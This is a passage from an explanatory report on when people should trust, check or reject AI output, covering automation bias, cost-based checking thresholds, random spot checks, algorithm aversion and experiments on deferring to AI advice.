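- An *error of omission* means missing a problem because the aid didn't point it out. For example, a pilot might fail to notice that the plane is at the wrong altitude because no warning appeared.
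- An *error of commission* means following the aid's wrong advice despite other information that contradicts it. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, although the other instruments look normal.

The account manager could make either error with a tool that flags risky clauses in contracts. It would be an error of omission if the tool didn't flag a penalty clause and she never looked for one. It would be an error of commission if the tool reported 60 days' notice and she used that figure, even though the colleague who negotiated the contract had mentioned 30 in an email.

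A worker could avoid an error of commission by paying attention to information she already has. To avoid an error of omission, she would have to look for a problem when nothing suggests there is one, which is much harder to keep up if the tool has been right for weeks.

Skitka, Mosier and a colleague found that people rely less on an automated aid, and make fewer errors of commission, when they are held accountable for accuracy. So automation bias seems to be partly a matter of effort rather than a fixed limit on what people can notice.

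### How AI advice affects people's willingness to say "I don't know"

People who know they don't know something have a reason to look it up. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments on whether AI advice weakens that reason. A total of 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

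The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, because a language model would probably get them wrong. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, gave wrong answers almost every time. In the first experiment, people in the AI group could ask the model each question. In the later experiments, the researchers showed them answers the model had given earlier. In some groups, people earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

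| Experiment | How people got AI advice | Money at stake | Declined to answer without AI | Declined to answer with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, live | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request, prepared | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | On request, prepared | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | On request, prepared | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | On request, prepared | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | On request, prepared | Yes | 41% | 8% |
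| 4 | Shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

People with access to AI almost stopped saying "I don't know", and they also gave fewer right answers. With no money at stake, people without AI answered about 27 percent of the questions correctly, while people with AI answered 9 percent correctly. If the AI group had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers, it would have given as many right answers as the other group. Some people must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

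Faulty AI answers can make people less accurate but more confident. In their second experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, the average was 30 without AI and 76 with it. Shaw and Nave, whose experiments also gave people faulty AI answers, found the same pattern. The lawyers with invented citations described by Ibrahim and colleagues may have been similarly confident.

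In the third experiment, the researchers reminded people of the payments before every question, which helped a little. People with AI asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of right answers rose from 11 to 16 percent, still well below the 27 percent for people without AI. The payments made people slightly more willing to decline, by a similar amount with or without AI, although the researchers had expected AI to weaken this effect.

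These results are strong evidence that a ready answer makes people less willing to admit ignorance, since the effect appeared in all five experiments. It is less clear how far they apply to work, because the participants were online volunteers answering trivia questions for small sums, not physicians or account managers using a tool in their own field. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that they didn't test an AI that is usually right or record whether people looked for the answer elsewhere.

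The researchers argue that participants who followed the AI can't have been delegating sensibly, because its answers were so unreliable. But people who had found AI tools accurate on other subjects had some reason to expect the same here. The researchers also tried several leading models, which were often right on most of these questions, and all failed only on the hardest. From the participants' point of view, asking the AI may have been a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

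### What defenders of expertise reply

Defenders of intuition object that many of these experiments tested people on tasks in which they had no practised skill, such as solving puzzles about bats and balls or remembering the uniforms in films. Kahneman and Klein agree that shortcuts mislead people only where they lack skill.

Experts make these errors too. In their 1969 study, Tversky and Kahneman asked experienced researchers and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases various experiments would need. Many relied on intuition and chose badly, although they knew the rules that would have given them a better answer.

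Kahneman and Klein point out that clinicians lost to formulas mainly on tasks where the cues were weak and uncertain. They know of no clear case in which clinicians missed a highly valid cue that a formula used. So Meehl's findings give the account manager little reason to doubt herself when she sees a regional total larger than the company total. They are a better reason for caution when a summary merely seems a bit off.

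Some professionals also judge accurately how much they know. When weather forecasters gave a 90 percent chance of rain, it rained 90 percent of the time, according to a study that Larrick and Feiler cite. Experienced bridge players and people who bet on horses were also almost perfectly calibrated. These people make many predictions and soon find out whether they were right. Their success suggests that confidence is sometimes informative, and it fits Kahneman and Klein's advice to look at a person's history of feedback.

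The most important objection in practice is that following an aid is often the right decision. Suppose the manager's tool is right 95 times in 100, and she feels uneasy about ten outputs for reasons unrelated to whether they are wrong. If she redoes those ten, she will on average discard 9.5 good outputs and catch 0.5 errors. An experiment in which nearly all the advice is wrong will make her look careless for trusting the tool, because it can't measure the time she saves when the tool is right.

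This is a good defence of someone who has nothing else to go on, but it doesn't excuse an error of commission, where the contradicting evidence was already available. If the manager has the email that mentions 30 days open on screen, the tool's record of 95 in 100 is no reason to ignore the email.

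## The case for a simple rule based on costs

Whether a record of 95 in 100 is good enough depends on how much trouble an error would cause and how long a check would take. The third answer to the account manager's problem starts from these two factors instead of her impression of the text. She can usually estimate both roughly, even when she has little idea whether a particular output is right.

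### Working out the thresholds

Let p be the probability that an output is right. The rule also needs three costs, which can all be in minutes of work:

- L is the loss from using a wrong output, including the time other people spend putting it right.
- R is the cost of discarding the output and doing the task yourself.
- c is the cost of a check. For now, assume that the check is perfect.

Each choice then has an average cost.

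| Choice | Average cost | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Use it unchecked | (1 − p)L | She loses L only if the output is wrong |
| Check it | c + (1 − p)R | She pays for the check, and redoes the task if the output is wrong |
| Reject it | R | She redoes the task either way |

Using the output costs no more than checking it when (1 − p)L ≤ c + (1 − p)R. Collecting the terms in (1 − p) gives the accept threshold:

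accept when 1 − p ≤ c/(L − R)

Rejecting costs no more than checking when R ≤ c + (1 − p)R, which simplifies to a second threshold:

reject when p ≤ c/R

Between the two, checking is cheapest.

If a report would take 40 minutes to write and 6 to check, and sending out a wrong one would lose 200 minutes, then c/(L − R) is 6/160, or 3.75 percent. The manager should therefore accept the report if she is more than 96.25 percent sure it is right. Since c/R is 6/40, she should reject it if she is less than 15 percent sure. A tool that is right 95 times in 100 falls just short of the accept threshold, because the expected loss is 10 minutes if she uses its report unchecked and 8 if she checks it.

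Checking a report can save time even when the report is probably wrong. If p, the chance that it is right, is 30 percent, a six-minute check has a 30 percent chance of saving 40 minutes of writing, or 12 minutes on average.

If c is more than R(L − R)/L, which is 32 minutes in this example, checking is never the best choice, whatever the value of p. The manager should then use the report if p is at least 1 − R/L, which is 80 percent here, and otherwise write her own.

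### Deadlines and imperfect checks

Suppose a deadline doubles the cost of each minute she spends today but doesn't change L, because the consequences of an error would come next week. The check then costs 12 and redoing the work costs 80. The accept threshold falls to 90 percent, since 12/120 is 10 percent. The reject threshold stays at 15 percent, because c and R have both doubled. So a person who checks less before a deadline isn't necessarily being careless. More errors will get through, but the extra checking needed to avoid them would have cost more than the errors do.

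Real checks also miss errors. If hers catches only 80 percent of them, each one it misses still costs her L, and the average cost of checking becomes 6 + (1 − p)(0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 200), or 6 + 72(1 − p). Without the deadline, she should accept above about 95.3 percent and reject below about 52.8 percent. The reject threshold moves much further than the accept threshold because the check is more likely to miss an error when the output is probably wrong, so starting again is safer.

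An imperfect check can still be better than a thorough one. The manager would need an hour to check her contract summary in full. Suppose she would need 80 minutes to write her own, she would lose 600 minutes to an error, and the tool gets nine in ten such summaries right. She could also spend five minutes searching the contract for the notice period and the penalties, which might catch half of the errors.

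| Choice | Average cost in minutes |
|---|---|
| Use the summary unchecked | 60 |
| Check it against the whole contract | 68 |
| Search for the key terms | 39 |
| Write her own | 80 |

These figures are invented, but they show that she doesn't have to choose between an hour of checking and none.

The rule also assumes that all errors cause the same loss and that her own work is always right. It compares average costs, which makes sense for decisions she repeats many times but not for an error that could ruin the company. L has to include losses to other people. If the client would bear the loss and the manager counts only her own time, she will check too little.

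Some recommendations, such as which of two good suppliers to approach first, also have no right answer to check against. For these, Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose testing how consistently the model recommends the same option as the question changes. They ask again, swap the order of the options, add realistic details and finally move to related situations. If swapping the order changes the recommendation, they treat it as having no support. In a test on 100 choices between two options, for six of the seven models, people agreed with one another significantly more on the choices where the model's recommendation stayed the same through more of the changes. People can agree and still be wrong, so these tests are only a rough substitute for p.

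### The same rule in medicine

Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) considered a physician who suspects a disease and can withhold treatment, test first or treat at once. They derived formulas for two thresholds for the probability of disease. The physician should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test in between. The thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test, and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

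In *Clinical decision theory*, Habbema (1995) considers a patient who may have a blood clot in a deep vein. He estimates that a clot kills 10 percent of patients without treatment and 2 percent with it, so treatment saves 8 in 100. Treatment causes fatal bleeding in 1 percent of patients who have no clot. An X-ray test called venography can show almost for certain whether there is a clot, but it kills 0.2 percent of patients.

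If the alternative is to withhold treatment, the test is worth its risk when 8% × p is more than 0.2%, which means p is above 2.5%. If the alternative is to treat at once, the test is worth its risk when 1% × (1 − p) is more than 0.2%, which means p is below 80%. The doctor should test when p is between those two figures. Above 80%, the doctor should treat immediately, even though up to one in five of these patients has no clot.

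Habbema doesn't expect doctors to do this calculation for every patient. He thinks experienced clinicians who know the method will apply its principles informally and develop a better intuition for what the full analysis would show. If he is right, practising with the rule helps train intuition.

A recent correction to the method suggests that people should check somewhat more than the original formulas imply. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan points out that the formulas treat every test as pass or fail, although many tests give a graded result. The best cut-off for a graded result depends on how likely the disease was before the test, and ignoring this makes the zone for testing too narrow. Many of the manager's checks are also graded, so if she recalculates three rows of a spreadsheet and one is a few cents out, she can take the error more or less seriously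 depending on how much she already trusted the formula.

### First impressions as a cheap test

A first impression of an output is also a kind of test, one that is unreliable but takes almost no effort. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) worked out how best to combine an unreliable test that takes little effort with a reliable one that takes much more. The first, which they call *weak verification*, is a score between 0 and 1 that software gives to a language model's answer. The second, *strong verification*, is something like a careful inspection by a person, and they take its verdict as final.

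They set the cost of a strong check at 1 and attach penalties to accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. They also assume that the score, w, is calibrated, so that 80 percent of the answers that score 0.8 are right. The average costs are then:

- a(1 − w) for accepting
- 1 for checking
- bw for rejecting

Here a and b depend on the penalties and on how often the model is right. As w rises, the cost of accepting falls, the cost of rejecting rises and the cost of checking stays the same. So the lowest-cost choice is to reject answers with low scores, check those in the middle and accept those with high scores. In this result, their two-threshold theorem, the thresholds are 1/b and 1 − 1/a, and there is a middle zone if the first is lower than the second.

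The account manager's rule has the same form. Subtracting (1 − p)R from each of her three costs and dividing by c gives their list, with a = (L − R)/c and b = R/c. In the report's example, a is about 26.7 and b is about 6.7, which again gives thresholds of 96.25 and 15 percent.

Treating a person's first impression as the quick score is an interpretation. Kiyani and colleagues tested only software scores, and a person's feeling has no number attached. But the mathematics doesn't depend on where the score comes from, so the manager's feeling can play the same role if it is well calibrated.

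Kiyani and colleagues show that a useful score must be sharp as well as calibrated, because skipping the strong check is low-risk only when the score is close to 0 or 1. The table below shows the value of sharpness, using this report's costs and a tool that gets 90 of 100 outputs right.

| What the person does with 100 outputs | Errors that get through | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Redoes everything | 0 | 4,000 |
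| Uses everything | 10 | 2,000 |
| Checks everything | 0 | 1,000 |
| Checks the 20 she doubts, which contain 6 of the errors | 4 | 1,160 |
| Checks the 20 she doubts, which contain 9 of the errors | 1 | 680 |

The person in the fourth row has some ability to spot errors, but she would do better to ignore it and check everything, because only 95 percent of the outputs she trusts are right, which is below the accept threshold. The person in the last row spots errors well enough to save more than five hours compared with checking everything. She also has to be well calibrated, or she might check the outputs she trusts as well and lose the saving.

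### Why some checks should be random

A person who checks only the outputs she doubts never finds out how many of the outputs she trusts are wrong. The algorithm that Kiyani and colleagues designed has the same problem. It keeps adjusting its two thresholds to hold the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection near chosen targets, but it can learn only from the answers it sends for a strong check. If its accept threshold were too low, it might accept nearly everything, and the errors that would show the threshold was wrong might never be found.

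To prevent this, the algorithm occasionally runs a strong check on an answer it would otherwise have accepted or rejected without one. If it does this one time in 20, it counts each of these results 20 times, to stand in for the similar answers it didn't check. Kiyani and colleagues prove that both error rates then stay close to their targets in the long run, without assuming anything about the questions, the model or the quality of the score. Checking more often at random makes the errors easier to control, but it takes more work.

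The researchers tested the algorithm on small Sudoku puzzles, with a language model proposing one digit at a time. With a strong check at every step, the system solved 44.2 percent of the puzzles and used 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. With the algorithm, it solved 43.1 percent and used 2.87, or 46 percent fewer. With the quick score alone, it solved 33.6 percent. On hard mathematics problems, the scores distinguished right from wrong less clearly, and saving checks reduced accuracy more. The algorithm reached 60 percent with two strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5 percent with 2.8 checks.

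The algorithm's decisions depend only on the score, and its error limits are averages over all the answers. It could therefore meet its targets overall while doing badly on one kind of question. A manager who combined her emails and contract summaries into a single estimate would run the same risk.

She can easily copy the random checks. If she uses 80 of every 100 outputs unchecked, checking one in 20 of those adds four checks, or 24 minutes. She should pick them by rolling a die or by another method unrelated to how the output looks, because she is testing her own impression. Four checks prove very little, but the results add up over time.

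### Reducing the rule to three questions

People won't solve inequalities before sending an email. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have studied how far people can simplify a decision before it gets worse. Like Kahneman and Tversky, they study mental shortcuts, but they have mostly looked for situations in which shortcuts work well.

One of their tools is the *fast-and-frugal tree*, a short list of questions in a fixed order. Every question except the last can end the decision with one of its answers, and the last question ends it either way. Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2011), in *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, describe one for emergency doctors who have to decide whether a patient with severe chest pain needs the coronary care unit:

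1. Does the electrocardiogram show a particular change? If so, send the patient to the coronary care unit.
2. Is chest pain the main complaint? If not, assign an ordinary bed.
3. Is any one of five other warning signs present? If so, send the patient to the coronary care unit. If not, assign an ordinary bed.

*Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics* (Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer, 2022) reports that the designers of this tree found it predicted heart attacks better than both doctors' judgement and a statistical model. The data came from only 89 patients, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

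Simple trees can do well because they have little to estimate. A complex model has to learn many weights, and with few cases it will partly learn patterns that appear in the sample only by chance. In simulations by Luan and colleagues, well-chosen trees did better than more elaborate models unless those models had about 500 cases to learn from. Few office workers have 500 checked outputs of one kind. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still don't understand very well which situations suit these trees.

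A tree based on the cost rule might look like this:

1. If this is wrong, would putting it right later take less time than doing the task myself now? If so, use it.
2. Could I check it in less than a tenth of the time that an error would cost? If so, check it.
3. Does this tool nearly always get this kind of task right? If so, use it. If not, do the task myself.

The first question covers cases where L is smaller than R, so using the output is always cheapest. The "tenth" in the second question suits a tool that is wrong about one time in ten. For a tool that is wrong one time in fifty, it should be a fiftieth. The third question is for outputs that would take too long to check.

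Based on the first question, the manager can use a rough agenda for an internal meeting straight away. Based on the second, she checks the client email and the spreadsheet formula. She also checks the contract summary, provided she does the five-minute search and not the full hour. This tree is an untested illustration, and it has three possible outcomes, while the trees in the research have two.

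Luan and colleagues also proved that the direction of the early exits determines how cautious a tree is. If the first question is whether the output contains any figures, a cautious tree sends every output with figures for a check and asks further questions about the rest. A lenient tree accepts every output without figures and asks further questions about the rest. The cautious tree always checks at least as many outputs, whatever the later questions are, because the lenient tree can only check outputs with figures. So a law firm and a marketing team could ask the same questions in the same order and still apply very different accept thresholds.

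The case for short rules is strongest when time is limited. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) simulated ten ways to choose between options that differ in several respects. They measured effort by counting small mental steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values. The most thorough method multiplies the value of each feature of an option by its importance and adds up the results. With enough time, some shortcuts came close to its accuracy with much less effort. When time was too short, several shortcuts were clearly more accurate than the thorough method, probably because they were closer to an answer when time ran out.

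No single shortcut worked well in every situation, so a good decision maker has to switch between shortcuts. In two experiments, Payne and colleagues found that people adapted to time pressure in ways that largely matched the simulation. The researchers later called someone who switches in this way the "adaptive decision maker".

People can also try too hard to be accurate. Payne, Bettman and Luce (1996), in *When time is money*, studied choices in which every delay reduced the payoff. In their simulations, just picking the option that was best on the most important feature worked very well. In their experiments, people told to emphasise accuracy earned less under this pressure than people told to save effort. All of this research is about choosing between options, not judging AI output, but delay hurts the manager in a similar way whenever other work is waiting.

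### Spending a few minutes on a long output

A long output contains many statements, and the cost rule can also help her decide which of them to check. The benefit of checking a statement is roughly the chance that it is wrong times the loss if it is. Dividing this by the time the check takes shows where a minute does the most good. Here are some made-up figures for the contract summary:

| Statement | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong (minutes) | Time to check (minutes) | Benefit per minute |
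|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges for late delivery | 10% | 400 | 4 | 10 |
| Notice period | 5% | 300 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Date of the price list | 5% | 60 | 3 | 1 |
| Supplier's address | 2% | 20 | 1 | 0.4 |

If she has 12 minutes, she should spend the first six on the late-delivery charges and the notice period. She could use the other six to read four random pages of the contract and check whether the summary reflects them. Starting from the contract gives her a chance of finding clauses that the summary leaves out.

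*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) explains the value of random checks like these, using the example of a conference schedule that has no conflicts according to a language model. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and breaks at least one, an organiser who tests one requirement at random will find a problem with probability at least 1/J. This holds however persuasive the model's arguments are, because they don't affect which requirement the organiser picks. Asking the model to clarify something may help the organiser decide what to check next, but Zhang and colleagues don't count the reply as evidence.

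Random checks are much better at finding widespread errors than at finding a single one. If the summary misreports something on only one of the contract's 40 pages, checking four random pages has a 10 percent chance of finding it. If it misreports something on ten pages, the chance of finding at least one error is about 70 percent. Once she finds an error, she should lower her estimate of p for the whole summary instead of just correcting that line.

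Several small checks can also be more reliable than one large one, because people make fewer mistakes on easy comparisons. But Zhang and colleagues show that adding checks only helps up to a point, because each one is another chance to reject a correct output by mistake and leaves less effort for the others. Their results depend on assumptions about how reliably people carry out checks of different difficulty, which they haven't measured because they ran simulations only with language models.

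### When p is only a guess

The main objection to the rule is that nobody knows p. The manager can estimate it from the tool's base rate and from how the output looks, but she could easily be wrong by ten percentage points.

An error of ten points in her estimate often makes no difference. With the costs of the report, checking is the best choice anywhere between 25 and 86.25 percent, so the error can change her decision only if her estimate is within ten points of one of those thresholds.

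| Real p | Her estimate | What she does | Extra cost compared with the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% or 70% | Checks | None |
| 10% | 20% | Checks | 2 minutes |
| 20% | 10% | Rejects | 2 minutes |
| 98% | 88% | Checks | 2.8 minutes |
| 88% | 98% | Uses it | 13.2 minutes |

Only the last mistake loses her much time. Overconfidence near the accept threshold loses her almost five times as much time as the same amount of underconfidence, so if she is unsure which side of the threshold an output is on, she should check it. Small misjudgements matter less, because close to the threshold the two choices lose her nearly the same amount of time. For example, if the real figure is 95 percent and she thinks it is 97, she loses two minutes.

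This reply is weaker than it looks because people tend to keep using tools that are usually right. Many of their decisions will then fall in the range where misjudging a tool's accuracy by ten percentage points matters a lot. A tool that is 88 percent accurate makes six times as many errors as one that is 98 percent accurate, but someone who sees only a few outputs a week may not notice the difference.

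The loss from an error is uncertain too. Habbema recommends trying a range of plausible values to see whether the decision changes. If L in the example could be between 100 and 400 minutes, the accept threshold could be between 90 and about 98.3 percent. The manager would still check an output she thinks is 80 percent likely to be correct. For one she puts at 95 percent, she would need a better estimate of the loss to decide.

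Evidence from medicine suggests that even trained people misjudge p. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used an algorithm to estimate patients' risk of a heart attack, compared it with doctors' decisions about whom to test, and then examined the patients' outcomes. Doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and who didn't benefit, but failed to test many whose risk was predictably high. Telling these doctors to test more, or to test less, would fix only half of the problem, because they were choosing the wrong patients.

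## The case for taking the decision away from the individual

If experienced doctors order tests for the wrong patients, an account manager may check the wrong outputs, even with a good rule for deciding when a check is worthwhile. Some researchers conclude that improving her judgement of individual outputs is the wrong goal. One proposal is that she follow the system by default wherever it performs better than she does. Another is that her employer or software determine in advance which outputs she checks and when.

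### Why overruling a better system adds errors

Suppose a tool sorts invoices into those that match the contract and those that don't. The tool is right 95 times in 100, and a manager working alone is right 80 times. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 23 of every 100 invoices. The tool will be right on about 19 of those, and the manager on about four.

If she always defers to the tool, five errors get through. If she overrules it in a random half of their disagreements, she corrects two of its errors on average but adds 9.5 of her own, for a total of 12.5. Even real skill at telling good advice from bad may not be enough. If she overrules the tool in three of the four cases where she is right and in only five of the 19 where she is wrong, she still ends up with seven errors, two more than if she had always deferred.

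The cost rule supports the same conclusion once it accounts for her own mistakes. In the earlier example, a report took 40 minutes to write and an error lost 200. If one in ten of her own reports is wrong, writing one takes an average of 60 minutes, including time lost to errors. When she has no way to check the tool's report, she should use it if it is at least 70 percent likely to be right, instead of 80. A quick check may still be worthwhile, because a tool can be better than she is and still make errors that are easy to find.

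People often refuse to defer even to systems that have outperformed them. Professionals have resisted statistical formulas ever since Meehl's review. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested one possible reason in five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first study, participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well past business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some participants began with 15 practice rounds that showed them the model's accuracy, their own, or both, while the others had no practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus.

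Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model and $1.38 by using their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform them. Their confidence in the model was about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among people with no practice. Seeing their own larger errors made no clear difference to their confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues call this reluctance to use the model *algorithm aversion*. It also appeared when people chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, and in a task where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

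Logg (2019) points out that this work is about what people do after seeing an algorithm make a mistake, though others have cited it as a measure of how often people use algorithms in general. So it doesn't conflict with the film-trivia experiments, in which people readily followed an AI that was nearly always wrong. A manager could trust a new tool too much in her first week, then too little after its first embarrassing error.

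Leaving the manager a little control may help. People will use algorithms if they can "(even slightly) modify them", according to the subtitle of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018). An employer could let the manager adjust a cost forecast by up to five percent, which would limit the harm she could do while making her more willing to use the forecast.

### People and AI compared with the better of the two

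The broadest evidence for deferring comes from experiments that measured how well people and AI did alone and together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 of these experiments. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person saw the AI's input and made the final decision.

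The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Where the person was better, the combination beat both by 0.46. One set of experiments used the same procedure and equally accurate AI on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
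| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, the people an AI outperforms are the least able to judge its output well, even though they most need to.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the pattern has held for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analysed 1,955 results from 420 papers, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the data. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone. The analysis included only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to appear, so many probably tested models weaker than today's. If AI has since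 improved relative to people, the case for deferring to it is now stronger.

### Where deference fails

The manager can defer sensibly only if she knows that the tool is better than she is at this kind of task. The hotel review and bird examples show how much this matters, but few employers have measured whether their tools are better than their staff. Even a tool that is better on average may be worse on one supplier's unusual invoices.

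She may also have information the tool wasn't given. If the colleague who negotiated the contract emailed her about a change to the notice period, a summary based on an earlier draft will get that period wrong however good the model is. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that an AI's output should count as one reason among others instead of replacing a person's judgement. On this view, a very accurate system would get a lot of weight, but the email would still matter. Almost any hunch can feel like special knowledge, though, so one sensible safeguard is to overrule a better system only when she can name a fact that it didn't have.

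Deference is also difficult for people who have to answer for the result. A lawyer who cites an invented case can hardly excuse it by telling the judge that the tool has an excellent record. Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that lawyers must verify by hand whatever AI produces, because they have duties to be honest and not to mislead the court. The more work they give to AI, the more they have to verify, so Yuvaraj concludes that the net benefit is often negligible. The argument is based on professional duty rather than measurements of lawyers' time, and it probably overstates how long verification takes for some tasks. Checking that a case exists, for example, takes much less time than finding a suitable one.

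A reviewer who expects to defer may also stop reviewing. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. It also describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions about mammograms. Over time, people who defer may lose the skill to do the job unaided. An employer who trusts a tool enough to want deference might do better to let it decide alone and use people's time for reviews that can catch errors.

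### The verification burden

Those reviews are harder than they look. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article from The Conversation that the Kansas Press Association republished, the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh uses the term *verification burden* for the time and mental energy people spend working out whether AI output is good enough.

People generally know when they have finished writing a report, but it is much less obvious when to stop checking one, because the checker doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. Feigh compares this to airport security, where screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones because they easily conclude that a rare threat isn't there. The comparison suggests that as an AI tool improves and makes fewer errors, people may find the remaining ones harder to catch.

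Finding an error also creates more work, because the checker has to correct it and then check again. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake they had found if fixing it took more effort. Finding nothing is also discouraging, since an hour of careful checking may leave the document unchanged. The checker often has little control over the work. Feigh borrows the term "responsibility-authority double bind" from the engineer David Woods, who used it in 1985 to describe situations in which automation makes the practical decisions but a person remains responsible for them.

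People may not notice how long all this takes. Feigh cites a trial in which experienced software developers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. Coding tools have improved a lot since the trial in 2025, so the 19 percent is out of date. The developers' mistake about their own time is a bigger problem for the cost rule, which relies on the manager's estimate of how long a check takes.

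An employer could relieve part of this burden by specifying how to check AI output. For a contract summary, it could require the manager to do the 12-minute check of two key terms and four random pages, and no more. Some errors would still get through, but she would no longer have to decide at four o'clock how much checking is enough, or defend that decision later.

### Making people decide before they see the AI's answer

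Software can also change how people review AI output. A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that makes people think before they accept an answer. For example, a program might hide its recommendation until the user has made a decision or asks to see it.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an influential early test of cognitive forcing, used decisions about nutrition. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than showing people an explanation did, but there was a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others. More recently, *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reported an experiment in which some added friction made people more accurate at reviewing AI-written text without significantly slowing them down.

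*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) shows why the results are often less impressive. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5 percent of the time. In the first of three experiments, the AI's answer appeared automatically for some pairs of photographs, but for others people had to press a key to see it. They pressed it for only 27 percent of those pairs, and then tended to follow the advice whether or not it was right. Not looking at the advice spared them some of the AI's errors, but they also missed its correct answers. Overall accuracy was about the same whether the answer appeared automatically or on request.

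In the second experiment, people always saw the AI's answer and could ask for a score of how similar the faces were. They seemed to ask for the score when they already doubted the answer, and they then followed the AI less, which made them less accurate when the AI was right.

In the third experiment, 86 people gave their own answer first and saw the AI's only if it disagreed. They could then change their minds. Here are the errors per 100 pairs:

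| Type of error | AI's answer shown from the start | AI's answer shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct AI answer | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Accepted a wrong AI answer | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so never saw its answer | – | 1.9 |
| Total | 7.7 | 6.8 |

Kokje and colleagues conclude from three experiments that delaying or withholding advice can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance. In the third experiment, people who saw that the AI disagreed with them made fewer errors of both kinds. They changed their answer 59 percent of the time when the AI was right and 16 percent when it was wrong. But when a person and the AI make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to reveal it. Counting these shared mistakes, people left more of the AI's errors uncorrected than when they saw its answer from the start, and the difference in total errors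 was small enough to be due to chance.

These figures also show that a person may add little to a good system. For every 100 pairs, people overruled the AI about 8.7 times, correctly in about 4.7 of them. Their final accuracy was 93.2 percent, less than a percentage point above that of the AI alone. The participants were online volunteers, and the AI was wrong about only three of the 40 pairs in each condition, so passport officers might do better or worse.

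Deciding first is practical for faces because it takes seconds. The manager would have to read a forty-page contract to form her own view of it, and then she would hardly need a summary. She could still spend a minute writing down the notice period she remembers and the clauses she expects before the summary influences her.

If a person and an AI judge the same case independently, a formula can combine their judgements, so nobody has to decide whether to accept the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that this improves accuracy. In an earlier face-matching study that Kokje and colleagues cite, combining the ratings of one trained examiner and an algorithm gave perfect accuracy. The method works best for ratings and forecasts, because written work such as contract summaries can't be averaged.

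### Explanations that raise trust

The evidence is mixed on whether having an AI explain its answers helps people judge them. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so the explanations may not be the reason.

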